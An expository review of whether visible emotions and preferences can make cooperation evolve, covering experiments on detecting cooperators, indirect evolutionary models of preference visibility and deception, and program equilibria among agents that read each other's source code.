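In 2013, Jean-François Bonnefon, Wim De Neys and Astrid Hopfensitz reported that people could judge trustworthiness from still photographs slightly better than chance when the pictures were cropped to show only the face, but not when they were passport-style pictures that included hair and clothing. If people lose this ability when they can see hair and clothing, it can't be much use in daily life. The shape of a face also fits Frank's theory poorly, because it is fixed and his signals are supposed to come from emotions.

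*Internalized impressions* suggests another way that looks could predict conduct. Participants first predicted how often others would trust them, then met ten people in turn and chose each time whether to lie. These predictions helped to explain the link between a trustworthy-looking face and honest behaviour. Someone with such a face may behave honestly because they are used to being trusted.

Smiles carry some information about whether a person will cooperate. Reed and DeScioli describe an experiment in which researchers filmed players discussing what they would do in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers distinguished felt smiles, which use the muscle around the eye, from more contrived smiles, which do not. Both kinds predicted cooperation, even though a defector could presumably have produced a contrived smile. If smiles work because they are hard to fake, only the felt ones should have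 been informative. Players who received a felt smile were not reliably more likely to cooperate, so it is unclear how much smiling helped the person who smiled.

The evidence that anger persuades people is stronger than the evidence that it is an honest signal, because an actress posed the angry face that drew higher offers. Blushing remains the best candidate for a sign that nobody can fake. However, the blushing studies that Reed and DeScioli mention test whether it helps repair trust after an offence, and someone choosing a partner needs to judge honesty before any offence occurs.

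The psychologist David DeSteno and his colleagues studied posture and gesture in 2012. Pairs of strangers talked in person or by web chat, then played an unannounced game in which each decided how many tokens to give the other. Those who had met in person predicted each other's giving more accurately. Four movements, taken together, were associated with giving less: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face. In a second experiment, a humanoid robot made these movements, and people expected it to give less than when it made other gestures. Using a robot let the researchers control every movement, but the experiment also showed that a machine with no feelings could produce the signal.

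Manson and colleagues used DeSteno's coding instructions to count the same four movements in 90 of their students. The students who made them more often were no more likely to defect.

They also gave the students a questionnaire that measured mild psychopathic traits, such as callousness and willingness to manipulate people. High scorers were more likely to defect on partners who had often interrupted them or with whom they had found nothing in common. Yet in one analysis, which took the partners' own decisions into account, partners expected high scorers to cooperate more than other students. This supports Collins's worry that psychopaths can appear trustworthy.

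### Is it accurate enough?

An odds ratio of 2.19 is roughly what an observer achieves if he trusts 60% of cooperators and 40% of defectors. How much such a reading is worth depends on how common cooperators are:

| Share of cooperators in the population | Share of cooperators among people who look honest | Share of cooperators among people who don't |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 18% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
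| 75% | 82% | 67% |

With the standard payoffs and the option of earning 2 alone, a cooperator should deal with anyone who is more likely than not to be honest. If a quarter of people are cooperators, she should deal with nobody, even those who look honest, and if three-quarters are, she should deal with everybody, even those who look dishonest. Reading people changes her decision only when cooperators make up between 40% and 60% of the population.

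Honest people do worse than defectors even in that range. If half the population is honest, people who look honest deal with each other, and the rest stay out, cooperators get an average payoff of 2.24 and defectors 2.96. In this version of Frank's model, cooperators can do better than defectors only if they look honest more than twice as often. In the experiments, they appear to look honest about one and a half times as often. Gauthier's condition, from the first section, also requires a ratio above two.

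An observer who reads both types equally well would have to be right about each more than two-thirds of the time. Two-thirds accuracy corresponds to an odds ratio of 4, which is above the confidence interval that Sparks and colleagues report. Without getting better at telling the types apart, people could improve their results somewhat by trusting only the clearest signals, but Sparks and colleagues found that they instead predict cooperation too often.

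Promises bring people closer to the required level. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, analysed data from 276 students who played a Prisoner's Dilemma with twice the standard payoffs. Some chose before meeting their partner. Others chose after ten seconds together in silence, or after a two-minute conversation in which promises were either allowed or forbidden. The earnings below are calculated from how many pairs cooperated, then halved to match the standard payoffs. After meeting their partner, students estimated how likely that partner was to cooperate. The prediction gap is how much higher these estimates were for partners who cooperated than for partners who defected.

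| Before choosing, the students | Cooperation rate | Prediction gap | A cooperator earned | A defector earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not meet | 21% | 6 points | 0.67 | 2.91 |
| Met in silence | 24% | 2 points | 1.33 | 2.86 |
| Talked without promises | 43% | 16 points | 2.06 | 3.46 |
| Talked freely | 77% | 37 points | 3.51 | 3.65 |

Only the 37-point gap is clearly different from zero. After free conversation, cooperators and defectors earned almost the same, but only 17 students defected, so the comparison is rough. He and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the rise in cooperation came from students recognising whom they could trust, and the rest from promises binding those who made them.

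The promise was the most useful clue. Of the 61 students who made one, 54 cooperated, compared with 3 of the 13 who did not. Cooperators were just over twice as likely as defectors to have made a promise (95% against 41%). But anyone can make a promise. Some defectors may have made none because they disliked lying, which would itself be a moral emotion. A defector without that scruple would have promised like everyone else, as all the players did in the groups that Frank and colleagues taped. Selection would favour such defectors, just as it favours falsebeards.

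These results also concern single choices. A student who cooperated with one partner might have defected against another, so the earnings do not show how consistent cooperators and consistent defectors would fare over a lifetime.

Strangers detect cooperators somewhat better than chance, but the evidence suggests they fall short of the accuracy that Frank's model needs, except perhaps when they can exchange promises. Longer acquaintance might raise their accuracy to that level, since our ancestors had years rather than minutes to study one another, but the evidence for this is thin and mixed. The few acquainted pairs in Brosig's experiment predicted each other perfectly, while those in the first experiment by Sparks and colleagues were right 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance. People who have known each other for years can also judge by past behaviour, so their accuracy could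 come from reputation rather than visible emotion.

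## What evolves when preferences are visible, hidden or sometimes visible

Frank's model compares two types of people, and it assumes that the honest ones tend to look honest. Selection could have produced many other types, including people who enjoy a partner's success and people who resent it. Economists have therefore asked more generally which preferences last if any can arise and partners can see them always, never or only sometimes.

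### Selection on preferences

In standard evolutionary game theory, individuals inherit actions, such as always defecting. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari instead modelled individuals who inherit preferences, a method called the indirect evolutionary approach. Each individual chooses the action she most prefers, given what she knows about her partner. Her action yields a fitness payoff, and preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common.

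*On the Evolution of Preferences* (Gamba, 2011) describes behaviour as adjusting quickly while the mix of preferences in the population changes slowly. Most models assume that by the time the mix changes, behaviour has settled into a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody would prefer to switch actions if everyone else kept theirs the same.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya used this approach in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) to study the visibility of preferences. In their model, random pairs of people from one large population play a game. Each player has a probability *p* of seeing exactly what her partner wants. Otherwise she knows only how common each set of preferences is. The two observations are independent, so one player may read the other without being read. Each then does what she prefers, given what she has seen and how people with each set of preferences behave.

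Dekel and colleagues let people rank the game's outcomes in any order. They call a population stable if, whenever a few people with other preferences arrive, the residents do at least as well as the newcomers and overall behaviour hardly changes.

### Fully visible preferences

Suppose *p* is 1 and everyone cares only about their own payoff. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, they all defect and earn 2 each. Now add a few people who would feel 3 units of guilt for exploiting a cooperator. This guilt makes them willing to cooperate with anyone who is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate too.

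When a guilt-prone newcomer meets a selfish resident, she sees what he wants, expects him to defect and defects too, so both get 2. When she meets another guilt-prone person, they can cooperate and get 4 each. If the newcomers make up a share *ε* of the population, they average 2 + 2*ε* while the residents earn 2. They can therefore spread however rare they are, because no defector looks like them. With Frank's overlapping signals, rare cooperators could not spread because too many defectors looked like them.

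Economists call this a secret handshake, after an argument that Arthur Robson published in 1990. Robson's mutants recognise one another by a signal that residents don't notice. They behave like residents when they meet residents, and do something better when they meet each other. Herold and Kuzmics (2009) point out in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* that the handshake in the model of Dekel and colleagues is not really secret, because residents can see the newcomer's preferences. But residents care only about the outcome of the game, and the newcomer defects against them just as another resident would, so they have no reason to treat her differently.

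The same argument applies to any population that plays inefficiently, meaning that each partner would get more if both played some other way. Under full visibility, a stable outcome must therefore be efficient. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual cooperation is efficient in this sense.

Three units of guilt are enough to start cooperation, but when preferences are visible they are too many to protect it, because partners can sometimes defect without losing the residents' cooperation. Suppose a newcomer is indifferent between all outcomes and so is willing to act at random. If she defects a third of the time, guilt-prone residents will see that she is two-thirds likely to cooperate and can still cooperate with her. She then averages 4.67, more than the 4 that residents earn from each other. Residents must refuse to cooperate with anyone who might defect if they are to keep such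 newcomers out. That requires exactly two units of guilt, the amount that makes exploiting a sure cooperator no better than cooperating with him.

### Hidden preferences

When *p* is 0, a newcomer without guilt can spread through a population of cooperators, as among Gauthier's opaque agents. More generally, if some other action would earn more fitness against what people currently do, someone who cares only about fitness will take it and can spread, because his partners can't see his preferences and respond to them. So when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in fitness payoffs, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

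Ely and Yilankaya reached this result in 2001. The same year, Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo found that self-interested preferences are stable in a wide range of settings when people interact in groups that are small compared with the population. Alger and Weibull conclude from the literature in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (2019) that evolution favours pure self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. When people know each other's preferences, pure self-interest is unstable in virtually all games.

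The result for hidden preferences describes how people behave, and different preferences can produce the same behaviour. Where everyone defects, a person with 3 units of guilt also defects, because she feels no guilt towards a defector. She earns 2 like everyone else, so selection doesn't remove her. Hidden guilt disappears only if something prompts her to act on it at a loss.

Gamba found an exception that depends on people having mistaken beliefs. Two players take turns to stop a game or continue it:

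| The game ends when | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| The first player stops at once | 1 | 0 |
| The second player stops | 0 | 2 |
| The first player stops on her second turn | 3 | 1 |
| Nobody stops | 2 | 4 |

Altruists, who want the largest total payoff, always continue. Selfish players who expect others to stop early will stop at their first chance, so they never find out how others would have played. If people take each role half the time and a share *q* of them are altruists, the average payoff is 3*q* for altruists and 0.5 + *q* for selfish players. Altruists therefore become more common once they exceed a quarter of the population, even though nobody can see who they are.

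This lasts only while selfish players don't understand how altruists behave. A selfish player who did would let the game continue, take 3 on her second turn and earn more than the altruists. Gamba's point still matters for games that unfold in steps, where people see what their partners did but not what they would have done in other situations.

### Preferences that partners sometimes see

Dekel and colleagues also have results for values of *p* between the two extremes, for outcomes in which everyone takes a definite action. A stable outcome of this kind must still be efficient when *p* is close to 1, and must still be a Nash equilibrium when *p* is close to 0. Mutual defection is unstable at any positive *p*, even if people can hardly ever read each other.

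Suppose *p* is 0.1 and the residents are selfish. This time the newcomers have an extreme sense of guilt, of more than 20 units, so each will cooperate even if her partner has only a one-in-ten chance of cooperating. A newcomer who can't read her partner assumes he is a resident and defects. If she recognises another newcomer, she knows he has a one-in-ten chance of recognising her too, so she cooperates.

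When two newcomers meet, both recognise each other 1% of the time and get 4 each. In 18% of meetings only one recognises the other, so that one cooperates and gets 0 while the other defects and gets 6. In the remaining 81%, both defect and get 2 each. A newcomer therefore averages 2.2 when she meets another newcomer, compared with 2 when she meets a resident. Only other newcomers exploit her, and they gain more than she loses. For any *p*, the average between newcomers is 2 + 2*p*.

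Mutual cooperation is also unstable at this level of visibility, because a selfish person among cooperators would go unread nine times out of ten and average a payoff of 5.6. So if *p* is small, the population can't settle on either everyone cooperating or everyone defecting.

More generally, suppose that cooperators trust anyone they can't read and defect against anyone they recognise as selfish. A selfish newcomer then averages 6 − 4*p*, which is more than a cooperator's 4 when *p* is below one-half. At one-half, partners trust a cooperator every time and a selfish person half the time, which is the same two-to-one ratio that Gauthier's condition requires when nearly everyone is honest.

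But in this model, people read a partner's preferences either perfectly or not at all. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, considers a signal about those preferences that is almost uninformative. Every strict Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which anyone who switched alone would do worse, is then stable, however often people receive the signal. Mutual defection is strict, so such faint signals can't undermine it.

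As in Frank's model, uncertain signals don't help rare newcomers, because most people who look like newcomers are really residents. The spread of cooperation therefore depends on whether people are ever sure of each other's preferences, and being sure one time in ten may help more than having a vague impression every time. Most signals that psychologists have measured provide something closer to a vague impression.

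Many games have fixed roles, such as buyer and seller, or investor and trustee. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, extend the analysis to these games by drawing the players in each role from a separate population. They too find a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable at any positive *p*. Under full visibility, an outcome can be stable only if nobody could do better without making someone else worse off. If visibility is even slightly imperfect, an outcome can be stable even when one side could gain at no loss to the other, as long as it is impossible to make everyone better off at once.

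With three or more roles, an efficient outcome may be unstable even if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. Mutants can arise in several populations at once and change their behaviour together when they meet. A mutant who loses with one combination of partners may more than make up the loss with another. Visibility helps groups of mutants to coordinate, which in larger games can destabilise efficient outcomes as well as inefficient ones.

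### Altruism and spite

The Prisoner's Dilemma offers only two actions. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, asked how much people should care about each other when they can choose more finely. In their game each player *i* picks a number *a*ᵢ and earns

*a*ᵢ(*κa*ⱼ + *m* − *a*ᵢ),

where *a*ⱼ is the partner's number, *m* is a positive constant, and *κ* measures how each player's action affects the other. If *κ* is positive, they could be partners in a workshop, each of whom is more productive when the other works hard. If *κ* is −1, they could be two firms that sell the same product, where every unit that one firm sells lowers the price for both.

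Each player wants to maximise her own payoff plus *α* times her partner's. An egoist has an *α* of 0, an altruist a positive *α* and a spiteful person a negative one. Given her partner's action, the player's best choice is

*a*ᵢ = [*m* + *κ*(1 + *α*ᵢ)*a*ⱼ] / 2.

The same formula describes her partner. If he can see that she will raise her action by one unit, he will change his own by *κ*(1 + *α*)/2, where *α* is now the weight he puts on her payoff. Call this response *s*. To earn the most fitness, she should take it into account. An extra unit then brings her an additional *κsa*ᵢ through his response. Someone who simply cares about her partner ignores his response but counts an additional *ακa*ⱼ for the benefit to him. When both choose the same action, the two amounts are equal if *α* = *s*. So she earns most if she cares about her partner exactly as much as he responds to her. Setting *α*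 = *κ*(1 + *α*)/2 gives the stable weight:

*α* = *κ* / (2 − *κ*).

When *κ* is 0.5, the stable weight is 1/3, so people value a partner's gain a third as much as their own. When *κ* is −1, the stable weight is −1/3, so they will give up some of their own payoff to reduce their partner's. Payoffs in the table are multiples of *m*².

| | *κ* = 0.5 | *κ* = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable weight on the partner's payoff | 1/3 | −1/3 |
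| Each of two egoists earns | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| One person with the stable weight earns against an egoist | 0.446 | 0.120 |
| That egoist earns | 0.465 | 0.090 |
| Each of two people with the stable weight earns | 0.469 | 0.094 |
| The most that both could earn equally | 0.500 | 0.125 |

In the workshop, an altruist's partner sees that she will work hard. Her effort makes his more productive, so he works harder too. She earns slightly more than an egoist would in her place, although he gains more than she does. If he couldn't see her altruism, it would lower her payoff to 0.441.

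In the market, a spiteful firm sells more than would maximize its own profit, given its rival's current output. A rival that can foresee this cuts its output, so the spiteful firm earns 0.120 instead of 0.111. But once spite has spread through the population, every firm earns 0.094, less than if all had remained egoists. No firm can gain by being the only one to give up spite, because an egoist facing a spiteful rival earns only 0.090.

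Bester and Güth trace the difference to whether the players' actions are strategic complements, where each player gains by doing more when the other does more, or strategic substitutes, where each gains by doing less when the other does more. Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov extended the model to spite in 2000. Visible decency can therefore help a player, and so can visible spite if it makes rivals back off.

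Other games give similar results. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel look for general conditions under which such results hold in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, and track the whole mix of preferences over time instead of testing one population for stability. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton credit them with showing that selection fails to eliminate dispositions other than self-interest in a wide variety of games (*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*).

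Spite can be stable under full visibility in Bester and Güth's model because people there differ only in the weight they put on a partner's payoff. The rule that only efficient outcomes can last under full visibility applies when any preferences can arise. A mutant can then choose 0.375*m* against spiteful residents, as they do themselves, and 0.25*m* with her own kind. She earns 0.094 from residents and 0.125 from fellow mutants, so her kind replaces the residents. A mutant of the same sort can displace the altruists in the workshop, who earn 0.469 when 0.5 is possible.

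Which result applies to real creatures depends on the preferences that mutation can produce. Assuming that mutation can only make a creature more or less kind is too restrictive, but assuming that it can produce any conceivable preference is no more realistic. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that a handshake requires a more complex strategy, and that the disadvantage of this complexity can keep it out of a population.

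### Preferences about the partner

The people modelled so far care only about what happens in the game, but real people also care whom they are playing. Herold and Kuzmics cite an experiment by Gary Charness and David Levine in which workers responded differently to the same wage depending on whether the firm had meant to be generous or had been lucky.

Herold and Kuzmics keep the model of Dekel and colleagues almost unchanged, but let preferences depend on the partner's preferences. This reverses the efficiency result. Suppose residents cooperate with each other half the time, which gives them 3 each, and want to harm anyone unlike themselves as much as possible. In the original model, newcomers who cooperate with each other would have displaced the residents. Here, residents recognise the newcomers and defect when they meet, which holds the newcomers to at most 2 in those encounters. If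 newcomers are 1% of the population, they average at most 2.02, and residents average about 2.99.

Because residents can punish any newcomer, almost any way they treat each other can last. Herold and Kuzmics show that every symmetric outcome is stable if it gives players more than their minmax payoff, the most a player can secure when her partner tries to keep her payoff low. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma the minmax payoff is 2, so stable populations can average anything above 2 and up to 4. The result still holds when visibility is slightly imperfect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, residents only need to notice that a newcomer isn't one of them, without identifying her exact preferences.

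They also find that preferences which ignore the partner's type are typically unstable, except perhaps in a very weak sense. Visibility favours people who treat partners differently according to their type, but it doesn't determine what they will demand of each other. A population could be stable because its members punish anyone who isn't honest, or anyone who doesn't share some wasteful custom. The theory can explain why moral feelings last once they are common, but it needs something else, such as history or competition between groups, to explain why those feelings concern honesty.

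### Choosing a partner

People meet at random in all these models, whereas the cooperators in Frank's model seek each other out. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, let people choose their partners. A set of partnerships is stable in their model if each pair plays an equilibrium and no two people would both rather leave their partners for each other.

When preferences are visible, neither pure self-interest nor pure concern for the total payoff is sure to win. Selfish people may get stuck in inefficient play, while people who care only about the total are easy to exploit. Suppose a job goes best if one partner does the dull half for a payoff of 2 and the other does the pleasant half for 6. Someone who wants only the highest total is content to do the dull half every time, so a selfish partner can always take the 6.

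Wang and Wu identify two kinds of preferences that avoid both problems. People with "morally constrained selfish" preferences insist on the highest total first, then want as much of it as they can get. Two of them can toss a coin for the pleasant half and average 4 each, so neither has to accept less from anyone else. People with "parochial efficient" preferences also want the highest total, but they value a partnership only with their own kind. They pair up with each other and cooperate fully.

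Morally constrained selfish people and parochial people do equally well until preferences are hidden. People then see only labels, which are any public features, and know how common each type is among those with a given label. A morally constrained selfish person in a bad partnership may hesitate to leave, because a new partner could be the wrong type and treat her worse. A parochial person gets nothing she values from an outsider, so she loses nothing by trying a new partner. In every stable outcome, people pair with others who carry the same label, and play is efficient within any label that might include parochial people. Parochial people earn at least as much on average as any rival type.

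That exception to the rule that hidden preferences lead to selfish behaviour depends heavily on the labels. Wang and Wu assume that people have correct beliefs about who carries each label and can change partners freely. They describe the partnerships that remain once everyone has settled, and explain only informally how people might get there. Before then, defectors would have a strong incentive to adopt the label of people who cooperate. Frank proposed hard-to-fake signals to solve that problem, and partner choice doesn't remove the need for them.

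### Paying to deceive

The models above fix in advance how visible preferences are. Robson and Larry Samuelson objected in 2011 that signals such as tightened lips and flashing eyes also evolved, as did the ability to fake them. An adequate theory should let the signals evolve together with the preferences.

In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) model people who inherit both preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication. Higher levels reduce fitness, for example because a larger brain uses more energy. When two people of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If she succeeds, she knows exactly what he wants and can make him believe anything about what she will do. If she fails, or if both have the same level, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium.

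Consider a population of conditional cooperators at the lowest level, who earn 4 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A deceiver convinces her partner that she will cooperate, then defects and gets 6. She gains 2 each time this works. Whether she does better overall depends on how often it works and what her sophistication costs:

| Level | Cost in fitness | Chance of deceiving the lowest level | Average payoff after cost |
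|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 60% | 4.3 |

The figures are invented. Deception lowers a player's expected payoff at level 2 but raises it at level 3. Heller and Mohlin divide the cost of each level by its chance of success, and call the lowest ratio the effective cost of deception. Here the ratios are 2.5 and 1.5, so the effective cost is 1.5. In nearly all games where players can punish each other, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. The gain here is 2, so cooperation is unstable.

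Mutual defection is not stable even when the effective cost of deception is low. Secret handshakes still work between people of equal sophistication, so in nearly all games only efficient outcomes can last. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the effective cost is below 2, no outcome is stable and the population keeps changing, much as Akdeniz and van Veelen expect. If it is above 2, everyone in a stable population has the lowest level of sophistication and no one deceives anyone. Frank's mixed population of honest people and cheats has no counterpart here, although different levels of sophistication can coexist in special cases such as Rock-Paper-Scissors, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

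Heller and Mohlin give deceivers more power than any real liar has, which makes it harder for honesty to survive in their model. But they also help honesty greatly by assuming that equally sophisticated people read each other perfectly. They stress how much depends on what players observe when nobody is deceiving anyone. The students in the laboratory experiments were presumably of similar sophistication, but they read each other far less accurately than the model assumes.

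## Agents that read each other's source code

Computer programs can come closer than people to the perfect reading that Heller and Mohlin assume, because one program can take another's complete source code as input. Even with the code, a program may fail to predict what the other will do. If each has to work out the other's choice before making its own, neither may ever choose. Since the 1980s, economists, logicians and computer scientists have found several ways to avoid this problem, and researchers have begun to test language models in such games.

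### The program game

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the source code of the others and outputs an action, and the actions determine the players' payoffs. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player could gain by changing only their own program.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) credits Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) with first showing that programs that read each other's source code can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

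In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Danielson wrote Gauthier's dispositions as short programs that test one another before they act. He thought a rational agent should be more selective than the constrained maximizer, and proposed a program that cooperates only if it must to get its partner's cooperation. It therefore exploits partners that cooperate unconditionally.

A submitted program is a commitment device because the player cannot intervene once it is running, whereas Gauthier's constrained agent could presumably go back on a choice. The partner's program also responds to the player's, so a player who submits a program that defects may lose her partner's cooperation.

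### Cooperating only with copies

The simplest cooperative program compares its partner's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Two players who both submit it get 4 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 2, so the original pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

To make the comparison, the program needs its own text. It can't contain a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Either the rules of the game supply the text, or the programmer writes a quine, a program that can reproduce its own source code.

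In biological terms, this program is a greenbeard that no falsebeard can imitate. Its identifying trait is its entire source code, including the instruction to cooperate with copies, so anyone who edits that instruction to make a cheat also changes the trait.

The same strictness makes cooperation fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a program that defects against a copy of itself when the copy differs only by an added comment, which the computer ignores. Two programmers who write the same idea slightly differently therefore get 2 each, although both meant to cooperate.

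### Cooperating on proof

Mihály Bárász and colleagues described a more tolerant program in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), building on unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev. The program looks for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. The original version considers proofs of any length, which no real computer could do. Critch, Dennis and Russell study a version that stops at proofs of *k* characters in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

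If its rules of proof yield only true statements, DUPOC cooperates only when its partner will too, so nobody can exploit it. Given a large enough *k*, it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator and defects against an unconditional defector.

The outcome is harder to predict when DUPOC meets another DUPOC, because each cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, giving them five minutes to discuss it in small groups. Around 95% guessed that the programs would find no proof and defect.

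Both programs cooperate if the length limit *k* is large enough. This follows from a theorem in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P be the statement that the two programs cooperate. If P has a proof within the length limit, the code guarantees that the programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. So the proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. A proof of P therefore exists, and the programs find it.

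The theorem sounds like magic, but the argument for it is short. Leaving aside the limit on length, it goes like this for DUPOC:

1. Construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then the programs cooperate". Logic allows sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose L is provable. The system can check its own proofs, so it can also prove that L is provable. Combined with what L states, this gives a proof that the programs cooperate.
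3. If there is a proof that the programs cooperate, they find it and cooperate.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if L is provable, the programs cooperate. This is exactly what L states, so these steps are a proof of L.
5. L is therefore provable, and by steps 2 and 3 the programs cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out a similar derivation and uses it to show that the pair of programs is an equilibrium. If a player switches to a program that defects, her partner's program can't prove that she will cooperate, so it doesn't cooperate either.

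Binmore claims that Gauthier's policy is mathematically inconsistent. DUPOC follows a very similar policy, and it provably cooperates with a copy of itself. The players here choose between programs, and in that larger game each does best by submitting one that cooperates. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a rational player should choose a worse action in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself.

Löb's theorem can also lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues describe a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD never exploits anyone and so looks kinder than DUPOC. The argument is the same as before, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". A proof that they will defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

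Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen to human institutions. Two companies may cooperate only because neither knows enough about the other to expect betrayal. If they then show each other their internal rules while still willing to defect, each may have reason to expect the other to defect. The researchers suggest that institutions adopt a policy like DUPOC's before they become transparent.

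Earlier work left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the question for one specific proof system. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DUPOC into CUPOD, and turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together, and the programs take opposite actions. Since nobody can exploit DUPOC, it must be the one that defects. With the standard payoffs, DUPOC gets 6 and CUPOD, the apparently kinder program, gets 0.

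Duclaux and colleagues took the sensible precaution of checking their results with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. They also refuted Critch and colleagues' answer to an exercise labelled "easy", about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my partner will defect". Critch and colleagues expected this program to cooperate with a partner that always cooperates. But logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first half is false, so a proof that the program won't cooperate is enough to make it defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so the program defects.

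Proof-based programs also reward only cooperation that they can verify, so they defect against a partner that is certain to cooperate but whose code is too tangled to analyse within the limit. If the limit *k* is 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates even with an unconditional defector, because that is too short for a proof that it will defect. A billion characters would be plenty, but trying every possible text up to that length would take far too long. Critch and colleagues reply that a program could try the most promising proofs first, and that two DUPOCs would finish in a fraction of a second if they began with the right one.

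### Running the partner's program

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld proposed a design that needs no proofs. The program cooperates outright with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise runs its partner's program and copies the resulting action. Without the chance of cooperating outright, two such programs would run each other forever.

When two such programs meet, each program in the chain either cooperates, with probability *ε*, and ends the chain, or starts another simulation. With *ε* at 0.1, the average chain contains nine simulations. The last program cooperates, the program that ran it copies this, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate and get 4 each.

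Suppose one player submits an unconditional defector instead. Her partner's program cooperates outright with probability *ε*, which gives her 6, and otherwise copies her defection, which gives her 2. Her average payoff is

6*ε* + 2(1 − *ε*) = 2 + 4*ε*.

This is below 4 as long as *ε* is below one-half. With *ε* at 0.1, she gets 2.4.

Defecting only some of the time doesn't help her either. If her program cooperates with probability *q*, she averages

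2 + 4*ε* + (2 − 4*ε*)*q*,

which rises with *q* whenever *ε* is below one-half, so she does best by always cooperating. The limit on *ε* depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with less to gain from defecting, where cooperation is an equilibrium for any *ε* up to two-thirds.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) argue in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this design has the practical advantage of working with large neural networks. It only has to run the network, about which it might be impossible to prove anything. It also responds in the same way to programs that behave alike, even if their code differs. But it depends on the partner's program behaving the same in a simulation as in the real game.

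### Programs by different designers

A player can't count on her partner choosing the same design, but Oesterheld showed in 2022 that some different designs still cooperate with each other. DUPOC, for example, cooperates with the simulating program. If DUPOC can prove that the simulating program will cooperate, DUPOC cooperates, and the simulating program copies it. So the simulating program will cooperate if DUPOC can prove that it will, and by Löb's theorem this means that DUPOC can prove it.

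Another design from Bárász and colleagues, PrudentBot, is closer to Danielson's selective program. It cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it and would defect against an unconditional defector. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. The simulating program would also fail, because it cooperates with an unconditional defector with probability *ε*. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the second test to require only that the partner defect with some minimum probability. PrudentBot and the simulating program then cooperate as long as this minimum is no higher than 1 − *ε*.

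| Program | With a copy that has an added comment | With the other designs in this table | With an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-matching** | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| **DUPOC** | Cooperates | Cooperates, except with copy-matching | Cooperates |
| **Simulating** | Cooperates | Cooperates, except with copy-matching | Cooperates |
| **PrudentBot (relaxed)** | Cooperates | Cooperates, except with copy-matching | Defects |

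(The simulating program still cooperates with the copy-matching one with probability *ε*.)

The last column matters for selection because unconditional cooperators in a population of DUPOCs earn 4 like everyone else, so their share can drift upwards. Any defector that appears can then exploit them. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could prevent this by driving unconditional cooperators out.

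### What the folk theorem allows

Reading code makes cooperation possible, along with many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, which describes the full range of payoffs that equilibria can produce. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could produce by acting independently, with or without randomizing, as long as each gets at least her minmax payoff, which is 2 in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma.

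Mutual defection meets both conditions. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither gains by switching, because the other player's program will still defect.

Very unequal outcomes can also be stable. Suppose Ann's program always cooperates and Bob's cooperates 60% of the time, and each program defects if the other's text differs at all from what it expects. Ann's average payoff is 2.4 and Bob's is 4.8. Ann may resent this, but any other program would get her at most 2. Bob can therefore use transparency to commit to a greedy demand as easily as to a fair one.

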